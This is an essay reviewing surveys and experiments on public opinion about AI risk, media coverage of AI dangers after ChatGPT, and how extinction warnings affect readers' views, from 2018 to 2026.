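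Films may have shaped public concern about AI, but survey evidence of their influence is limited. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Moessner and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021) lists social media, television reports, and films or TV shows as the main places where those people learned about AI. But only 14 of the British respondents mentioned fiction when they described AI, most often Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* British tabloids often illustrate AI news with the robot from the *Terminator* films, yet poorer and less educated respondents were less likely than better-off ones to have heard of machines overpowering humans (39% against 47%). People can still absorb an image from a film without naming it in a survey.

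The survey offers firmer evidence about lack of control, one of the qualities that made people dread a hazard in the nuclear-era research. Almost 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Nearly 30% thought nobody wanted their views, and one of them wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" Some thought they lacked the expertise, and others thought the technology would go ahead whatever anyone did.

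### What Americans thought of AI in 2018

The most detailed survey of these years came from the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 adults online between 6 and 14 June 2018. Because its panel is opt-in, YouGov kept 2,000 people who matched a sample from a large government survey on gender, age, race and education, then weighted them. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance so that they could not try different methods until one produced a finding. They still called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

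Respondents first read a definition of AI as computer systems that do tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence. They also saw five uses chosen at random from a list of 14 that included translation and diagnosing disease. Then 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% were neutral and 10% did not know. Support was 57% among college graduates and 29% among people with no more than a high school education. It was 47% among men and 35% among women.

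This looks more favorable than Monmouth's polls, probably in part because the surveys defined AI differently. Monmouth described machines that think for themselves, while Zhang and Dafoe listed useful things that computers already did. The polls also asked people to judge different things, and a person can support developing something they think might do harm.

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and Dafoe tested what people understood by "artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" and "robotics". They gave each random group one of these terms, undefined, and asked which of ten products used it. All ten used AI or machine learning. Among people given the term AI, majorities picked virtual assistants (63%), social robots (64%) and driverless cars (56%). Most did not think Google Search, Google Translate, Netflix recommendations or Facebook's photo tagging used it. Some had not paid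 attention, since people who rushed the survey or took very long over it selected fewer products. Others may have stopped counting a tool as AI once it became ordinary.

The label did not always affect the answers. About eight in ten respondents agreed that the technology needed careful management, whether the question referred to AI, robots or both. Only 6% disagreed, though the statement is easy to agree with.

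Respondents also judged global risks, defined as events that could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Each person saw five of 15 risks, estimated how likely each was to happen within ten years, and rated how bad it would be on a scale where 2 is moderate and 3 is severe. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives the averages.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
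| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Extreme weather events | 65% | 2.73 |
| Conflict between major countries | 60% | 2.68 |
| Terrorist attacks | 60% | 2.62 |
| Large-scale involuntary migration | 57% | 2.65 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Global recession | 56% | 2.61 |
| Failure of regional or global governance | 55% | 2.46 |
| Water crises | 54% | 2.90 |
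| Food crises | 52% | 2.76 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |

AI shared last place for likelihood and came second from last for impact. The percentages themselves mean little, because taken literally they imply that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within a decade. The researchers suspect that people drifted towards the middle of the scale, and another question supports this. Respondents gave a 55% chance that accidents with critical AI systems would affect large numbers of Americans within ten years, although the description mentioned a tenth of humanity dying. They rated these accidents as likelier than harmful consequences of AI in general, which is inconsistent because such an accident would be one of those consequences.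 The ranking is more informative than the percentages, but it only reflects what people expected, and they ranked infectious disease twelfth less than two years before COVID-19.

The survey also found that, on average across 13 AI problems, 85% of Americans aged 73 and over thought it was very important for companies and governments to manage the problem, compared with 40% of those under 38. By 2026, Pew's surveys showed that most people under 30 were worried too. In the earlier survey, 41% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public interest, compared with 26% for the federal government. Confidence in Facebook was far lower than in the industry as a whole.

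### An early date and a mild reaction

Zhang and Dafoe then asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical person. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe also fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50% chance in 2026, compared with 2061 for AI researchers surveyed in 2016.

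The researchers had forecast a harder milestone, machines that beat all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this difference explained a 35-year gap, because a pilot survey using a third definition, a machine as capable as an average person, had also produced early dates. Respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering gave only slightly later dates than everyone else.

The same people who thought such machines would probably exist within ten years ranked harm from AI last in a list of risks for that period. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that respondents may have expected the damage to come later, or may not have seen AI as a serious global risk. Either explanation weighs against the assumption that expecting such machines soon is enough to alarm people, which researchers later tested in experiments.

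When asked about the long-run effect on humanity, 34% expected it to be bad and 26% expected it to be good. The 34% included 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. Support fell from 41% for AI in general to 31% for these machines, which 27% opposed.

The AI researchers had given "extremely bad" an average probability of 9%, which is not directly comparable to the public's 12%. The researchers spread their probabilities across all the outcomes, while each member of the public picked one, so the 12% is the share of people who chose "extremely bad". When Zhang and Dafoe put both groups on one scale from −2 to 2, the researchers averaged 0.08 and the public −0.17, both close to neutral.

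The survey's last experiment tested whether warnings change what people want done. It randomly assigned people to read a short news article about an AI arms race between the United States and China, or no article. An article quoting Elon Musk on the risk of catastrophic war made people less willing to invest in military AI. An article quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people instead of destroying civilisation made no detectable difference. With roughly 500 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

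## Chatbots, the pause letter and the extinction statement (2023)

Between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52%. The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by ten points, and the share who felt more excited fell by five. We can't tell from these totals which individuals changed their minds, but most of the increase seems to have come from people with mixed feelings rather than from enthusiasts.

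### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that could answer almost any typed request in fluent prose, on 30 November 2022, two weeks before the first of those surveys. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) reports that it had 100 million monthly users within two months, faster growth than any earlier consumer application. Journalists noticed it early, but online coverage did not increase much until January and February 2023, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). In those months BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft added a similar chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Google announced a rival, Bard.

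The public warnings began in March, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. AI researchers and company heads signed it. A week later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time for shutting down development altogether. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues at the DAIR Institute responded that attention should go instead to the harms AI was already causing.

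Two students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, contacted the first hundred signatories of the pause letter to ask why they had signed. Relatively few were worried about a looming threat to humanity, according to a Wired report that MIT News summarised.

In early May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, left Google to speak about the risks of AI. Campaigners soon cited his departure. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction, uses it to support moving the most advanced AI research into a secure international facility.

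On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy organisation, published a 22-word statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis. Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* reported two weeks later that a California congressman and a former president of Estonia had also signed.

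According to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), the signatories kept the statement to one sentence because they did not agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told The New York Times that they had not wanted to push a menu of 30 possible interventions. Keeping it short attracted many signatories but left the frame incomplete, since readers learned how grave the problem was but not who was to blame or what anyone should do.

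In November the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted governments and companies at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. A researcher writing on a University of Nottingham blog had searched the British press for stories on AI and existential risk. The earliest headline, from 2007, included the phrase "the power of the gods", and the latest was about Sunak's plan to rein in "existential" risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) records that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential risk at the summit. The summit took place three months after Pew's second survey, so it cannot explain the jump.

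### More stories, and more of them about danger

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The articles came from 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites, all free to read. A program labelled every sentence that mentioned AI by the kind of situation its words describe, such as a warning, a crime or a statement.

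After ChatGPT's release, the share of articles with at least one danger label rose modestly, from 37.7% to 44.8%, while the number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842. That works out to about 50 articles a month that mentioned danger before the release and about 377 after it. Readers saw far more alarming stories mainly because total coverage had grown. The growth may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

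Two of the researchers' annotators also read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. In the rest, AI helped against a danger or the sentence took no clear side. Much of the increase concerned fraud and abuse. Sentences about broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to about three in ten.

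British headlines were more dramatic. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, sorted 671 of them from January to May 2023 by hand, placing 37% under "impending danger", 26% under explanations of what the products do, 13% under useful abilities and 11% under failures and misuse. The 37% covers more than talk of extinction, since it includes a Daily Mail headline about a quarter of jobs being at risk as well as an Independent headline in which Elon Musk warned of "annihilation". The danger share was 47% at The Times and 32% at The Guardian, but Roe and Perkins found few consistent differences between right-leaning and left-leaning papers, whereas Brennen and Nielsen had found clear differences five years earlier.

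Sanguinetti and Palomo reached a milder conclusion from 1,682 headlines in ten newspapers from the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. Software that rates the tone of a text classed more headlines as positive than negative both before and after ChatGPT's release, although the negative share rose by 59% and the positive share fell by 26%. They distrust such ratings because a headline about detecting breast cancer in the poorest women could count as positive or negative, so they built an index of "AI anxiety" from nine features, including headlines that use a human verb for AI, ask a question or mention a machine uprising. The index rose by 61% in the five regional papers and fell by 7% in the five national ones. This contrast is tentative, because the nine features are only weakly correlated and some regional papers had printed very little about AI before.

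*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that the tone was already mostly cautious in 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal in the year to June 2022. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it.

### How much of it was about extinction

The largest count comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers 42,853 English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the 16,312 that reported some harm from AI and sorted the harms into types. An article could count under several types.

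| Harm reported | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal harm of any kind | 50.6% |
| Economic harm, such as lost jobs (part of societal) | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics (part of societal) | 18.5% |
| Harm to legal rights, such as privacy violations and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Harm to people's thinking, feelings or relationships | 14.2% |
| Abusive, sexual or violent content | 8.3% |
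| Existential threats, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

Existential threats therefore appeared in about 1,180 articles, fewer than 3% of those collected, while economic harm appeared in more than three times as many.

The model put about 15% of harms into a plainly wrong category when the researchers checked it against 1,060 they had sorted themselves. The researchers could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles, which left out newspapers behind a paywall. The share of articles is also a poor measure of prominence, because a front-page story on the May statement counts the same as a passing quotation deep in a story about schools. An average over almost three years could also hide a few weeks of heavy coverage of extinction in 2023.

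Existential threats made up 9.0% of the harm coverage in both Europe and the Middle East, the highest share of any region, while Africa had the lowest. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential threats more often than left-leaning ones did (9.1% versus 6.8%) and environmental damage less often.

The same researchers looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), using a different list of harms. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6% of South African articles about harm from AI, 37.3% of American ones and 25.1% of Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious people appeared least often in the American press (31.1%) and most often in the Australian press (38.6%).

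In the United States, 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets covered misuse, compared with 36.2% from left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets' examples of misuse included a government trying to "make AI woke", while left-leaning outlets' examples included systems that spread extremist content. In articles about unsafe AI, left-leaning outlets described safeguards that users could easily break, while right-leaning ones described extinction or loss of control. Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets, so a few outlets that published many articles may account for much of these differences.

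The corpora end in October 2024, so they cannot show whether discussion of extinction has since grown or shrunk relative to discussion of jobs. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that research on AI discourse at this scale is still relatively scarce.

### Whose voices readers heard

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined Swiss, German, British and American newspapers from November 2020 to November 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Business people and scientists were the main voices, stories about progress and economic effects dominated, and ethics received little space. Ryazanov and colleagues found that after the release, more sentences reported somebody's statement and more mentioned a chief executive, minister or other leader. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa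 Clara University, complained to CJR that coverage tends to lead with what companies say their technology will do.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. All three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, and treated its arrival as unavoidable but its course as open. Magalhães argues that this framing served the large technology companies, because it left little room for people who would refuse the technology outright. It might also have strengthened the feeling that ordinary people have no influence over AI, which Cave and colleagues had already found among most British respondents.

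In Sweden, a few academics wrote most of the opinion pieces about long-term AI risk. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) classifies 74 Swedish opinion pieces about AI published up to October 2023. The main argument concerned a present or near-term risk in 31 of them, a hypothetical or existential risk in 11, and no risk in 32. Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11. Politicians, campaign groups and computer scientists wrote none. One of the researchers had co-written one of the 74 pieces, under a Swedish headline meaning that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems, but a colleague classified that piece.

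### The first polls on catastrophe

Two organisations with an interest in AI risk polled Americans in 2023. Rethink Priorities is a think tank with close ties to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It ran its own online poll on 14 April, about three weeks after the pause letter, and weighted the answers of 2,444 adults to match the population. The AI Policy Institute, a new think tank that favours caution in releasing AI, commissioned YouGov to question 1,001 people between 18 and 21 July.

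Elsey and Moss designed the Rethink Priorities questions in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023) partly in response to a YouGov poll from the same spring. YouGov had asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race. Elsey and Moss objected that respondents could read this as asking how likely extinction was, how bad it would be or how anxious they felt. They therefore asked separately how likely extinction was within a set period and how much people worried about AI in daily life.

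| Pollster, 2023 | What respondents were judging | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January | Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten human existence | 55% |
| YouGov, spring | Very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, spring | Extinction from AI very or somewhat likely, no time limit | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
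| Rethink Priorities, April | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | AI the likeliest of several causes of human extinction | 4% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | About 75% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event | 86% |

The last two rows, from Axios' *Exclusive poll*, use the word "could", so even somebody who puts the odds at one in a million can agree. The Rethink Priorities questions asked people to compare AI with other dangers or to think about dates, and most of the alarm disappeared. Nuclear war ranked first among causes of extinction, with 42%, and AI ranked below asteroids.

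In the April poll, 72% said that in their daily lives they worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI. Asked about its overall effect, 48% expected more good than harm and 31% more harm than good. In Monmouth's January poll, those expecting more harm had outnumbered those expecting more good by more than four to one. Elsey and Moss suspected that Monmouth's description of AI had made people imagine something hostile. Their own scale also had more mildly positive options.

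Answers on policy were steadier. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it. Support was 58% to 61% across YouGov's three versions of the question. Elsey and Moss had added a sentence about technology leaders who disagreed with the pause and left out the number of people who had signed the letter. Those changes may have lowered support by a few points, although YouGov still found 60% in favour with a version that also mentioned the opposition. In July, 72% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents wanted AI development to slow down and 8% wanted it to speed up. Axios reported that 62% were more or less concerned and 21% more or less excited. Pew's survey ten days later offered a middle answer and found lower shares for both.

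Both sponsors had reasons to want a worried public, and the one that favoured caution got the larger numbers. But Rethink Priorities published results that weakened the case for public alarm, and warned in its report that people did not seem to think about the danger much.

### The charge of a manufactured panic

Sociologists use *moral panic* for an outbreak of public alarm that is out of proportion to its cause and usually fades. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, applied the term to fears about AI. He borrowed a comparison from Prohibition in the United States, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because they profited from illegal alcohol. In the same way, he argued, sincere believers in AI catastrophe were helping company heads who hoped regulation would keep out competitors.

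In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt traced the warnings to effective altruism and the overlapping "rationality" movement. Three rich donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, had funded the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt complained that journalists quoted these organisations but rarely mentioned who funded them.

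Some critics of the industry agreed with Andreessen that people were promoting fear of AI for their own gain. They agreed on little else, since he wanted less regulation and most of them wanted more. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) collects their arguments that talk of extinction makes a company's product look powerful, attracts investors, and lets executives call for regulation of imaginary future systems while avoiding rules for the ones they sell. News companies benefit as well, and Roe and Perkins suggest that competition for online readers encourages sensational headlines.

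Weiss-Blatt's point about disclosure is fair, because readers can better weigh a campaign group's claims if they know its donors care about extinction. But neither the group's funding nor Andreessen's investments show that the claims on either side are false. Hinton gave up a senior post to issue a warning, so he is a poor fit for the role of "bootlegger", someone who supports regulation for profit.

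The dates fit the panic theory less well. In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, more than half of Monmouth's respondents were already worried that AI could threaten human existence. Three weeks after the letter, only 4% in the Rethink Priorities poll named AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Coverage of harm was mostly about jobs, privacy, discrimination and deception, not the subjects Moskovitz and Tallinn's grantees are accused of promoting. A panic should also have subsided, but Pew's figure for concern has hardly changed since.

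Calling the alarm a moral panic assumes that the fear was out of proportion to the danger, but people disagree about how dangerous AI is.

A weaker version of the charge is still defensible. A small group of organisations brought the risk of extinction to the attention of heads of government within a few months, and news stories about AI's dangers multiplied. People might also have become more concerned without believing in extinction, because AI's developers appeared frightened of it. The theory of social amplification predicts this kind of response.

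### Why the dates cannot separate news from experience

Even the claim that coverage in general, rather than a campaign, raised concern is hard to test from the order of events. Pew did not ask its question between December 2022 and the end of July 2023. In that gap, millions of people tried a chatbot, GPT-4 appeared, the pause letter came out, Hinton resigned and the extinction statement followed. Any of these, or something else, could have caused the jump in concern between the two surveys.

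These possible causes also contributed to one another. Journalists wrote about ChatGPT because people were using it, and people tried it because they had read about it. The letter's signatories were reacting to the same improvement in the technology that users could see. Sanguinetti and Palomo counted 44 headlines in November 2022 and 446 in May 2023, with an increase every month, but the number of people with some experience of chatbots was growing too. That experience could be second-hand. For example, a teacher who received suspiciously polished essays could learn something about AI without reading the news or using a chatbot.

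Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, the founders of research on *agenda-setting*, proposed in 1972 that the news has more influence over which subjects people think about than over what they think. Bruinsma and colleagues cite Swedish evidence that the public came to see issues as more important after the traditional media covered them more. On this theory, a surge in AI stories should first have made AI seem a more important issue. Yet in 2026, after three years of high concern, hardly anyone named technology in Gallup's open question. That counts against news volume as the whole explanation, although AI was competing with wars, prices and elections for the few places in people's answers.

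Pollsters could do better by asking the same people every month what they had read about AI, whether they had used a chatbot and how they felt. The results would still be hard to interpret, because curious people tend to both read about AI and use chatbots, and worried people may seek out worrying news. Randomly assigning people to see different messages avoids this problem, but only works for messages short enough to show during a survey.

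## Experiments on extinction messages (2023–2026)

After the extinction statement of May 2023, critics said that such warnings drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Researchers tested this claim with survey experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read different texts. Campaigners who believed the warnings wondered why so few people had taken up the cause, and tested their own messages against each other to see which ones people preferred.

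### The claim that talk of extinction distracts

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar*, they called stories about existential risk fearmongering and wanted serious discussion of actual risks. A week later The Washington Post described the danger as purely hypothetical. In Scientific American that year, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender also urged people to concentrate on real harm, and complained that too much AI research came from corporate laboratories or industry-funded academics. Britain's House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, though its committee did not rule out a catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

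*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the argument that talk of extinction distracts from current harm into two steps. The first is that such talk has effects such as attracting investment or making technology executives prominent in the debate, and the second is that these effects draw attention away from current harm. Both steps are open to doubt, because the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment in AI need not make anyone forget its faults. The argument is stronger when the talk is very abstract, deals only with systems that do not exist yet and openly plays down present harm.

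Some critics feared that extinction messages would make ordinary readers stop caring about biased software or lost jobs. Others, such as Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, feared losing funding and lawmakers' time. A survey experiment can test only the claim about readers.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three online experiments with 10,800 people in all in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Everyone came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody participated twice. The researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, but the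 participants were volunteers, not a probability sample.

Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences between newspapers would not affect the results.

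Participants then judged existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, which the researchers call *capability*. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording might combine different judgments, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third, they used all three measures.

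The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating. Capability appears twice for June because participants rated it on two scales.

| Judgment | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
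| Capability, immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

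The average would rise by 0.28 if 28 of every 100 people moved up one point. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. By chance alone, three or four of 69 tests would fall below 0.05, so the adjusted P values set a stricter standard.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, and there is little sign that they made anyone less concerned about immediate harm. In February, they even raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing immediate harm.

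One result fits the distraction claim. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted P value narrowly missed the threshold. They also rated those harms as somewhat likelier, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Reading about the end of humanity might well make a biased hiring program seem less serious without making it seem rarer. But the June experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one from each category, found a small change in the opposite direction, so the May result was probably a fluke.

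In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. This goes further than the three main measures support. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and AI more capable of causing them, but these measures do not cover worry, which is a separate judgment. Participants also rated the impact of both kinds of risk about equally, which is hard to take literally when one of them could end humanity. Perhaps they gave a high rating to any serious risk.

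The experiments also lasted one sitting, while the critics were worried about years of coverage. People can rate every danger highly on a questionnaire, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the findings as evidence against distraction in individual readers, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

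Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, said after the article appeared that he had been wrong to make the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the fear about policy had not come true either. His example was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which he thought had benefited both people worried about catastrophe and people worried about current harm. That is a reasonable reading of one policy, but we can't observe what the same government would have done in a year without extinction headlines.

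### Longer texts and a live audience

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people much more to read in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, which mainly tested whether it matters when writers describe AI in human terms, for instance by saying that a model thinks. Sanguinetti and Palomo had counted such verbs as a sign of anxious coverage. Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about AI, either with or without the human language. The two versions affected readers' opinions about equally, with any differences too small to matter.

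Another 97 people read a packet that the researchers called "Doomsday". It contained excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers dropped anyone who failed a comprehension test.

Hou and colleagues report the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a change means the data are ten times as probable if opinion changed as if it did not. The factor in favour of a change was about 147,000 for a more negative view of AI's impact on society and 37 for less confidence in safety testing. The factor was 7 in favour of no change in views on whether AI would replace human workers. The evidence was inconclusive on loss of human control, the danger most closely related to extinction.

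Some of this may come from the questionnaire, because the researchers asked different questions about control and safety testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. The second set may simply have drawn gloomier or milder answers. The result for the question about society is the most convincing because that question was the same both times. It suggests that a warning of catastrophe can worsen people's general view of AI without changing their opinion on a particular danger such as unemployment.

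In a small pilot study, Wilson gave people a three-minute article about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risk, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high, because people are poor judges of how much a text has changed their views and can guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

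The largest recorded changes in opinion come from a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes, both drawing him out and raising counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes for questions. About 180 people attended. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports matched survey answers from the 89 people who responded both before and after.

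The survey asked people to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%", which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the shift look larger than it was, because a median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle change their minds. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience chose the same range both times.

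| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views changed most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The fall among experts was two people out of ten.

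The people who chose to attend Soares's talk were unusual. Before he spoke, 93% of them agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll in 2023 and about 40% in a survey of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Other audiences might therefore respond differently, but self-selection can't explain why attendees changed their answers. Social pressure might, since they had just spent an hour hearing the case, though the survey's anonymity reduces that concern a little. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and they were measuring the persuasiveness of Soares's own talk.

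### Ranking messages against each other

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared messages to help campaigners with a limited budget choose between them. It used best-worst scoring, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans from online panels were shown messages from a set of 18, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages. On each screen they picked the message most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

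The 1,063 respondents each saw 15 sets of four messages. That is 63,780 message displays, or about 3,540 per message, and the average respondent saw each message a little over three times. Picking the best and worst message in a set reveals most of a person's ranking of the four. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D, which settles five of the six possible pairs. A rating scale often reveals less, because many people give everything high marks.

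The simplest score for a message is the number of times people chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times it was shown. A message shown 3,540 times, with 1,200 best and 700 worst choices, would score 500 ÷ 3,540, or about 0.14. Every screen produces one best and one worst choice, so the average score across all messages is about zero.

Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second, with weapons of mass destruction in the middle. People were more likely to reject than to choose messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

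Three messages are a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered its theme's score, which would have been about zero without it. Messages about existential risk might have scored better with different wording. The messages about children all scored about equally well, so that result probably depends less on wording.

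Best-worst scoring also doesn't measure whether a message changes anyone's beliefs. A respondent may be alarmed by an extinction message they rank last, or find a jobs message dull even though they rank it first. The method also forces people to choose between two concerns even when they care about both equally. When pollsters ask about one danger at a time, the gap largely disappears. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and in their own five-country survey, 57% were concerned about jobs.

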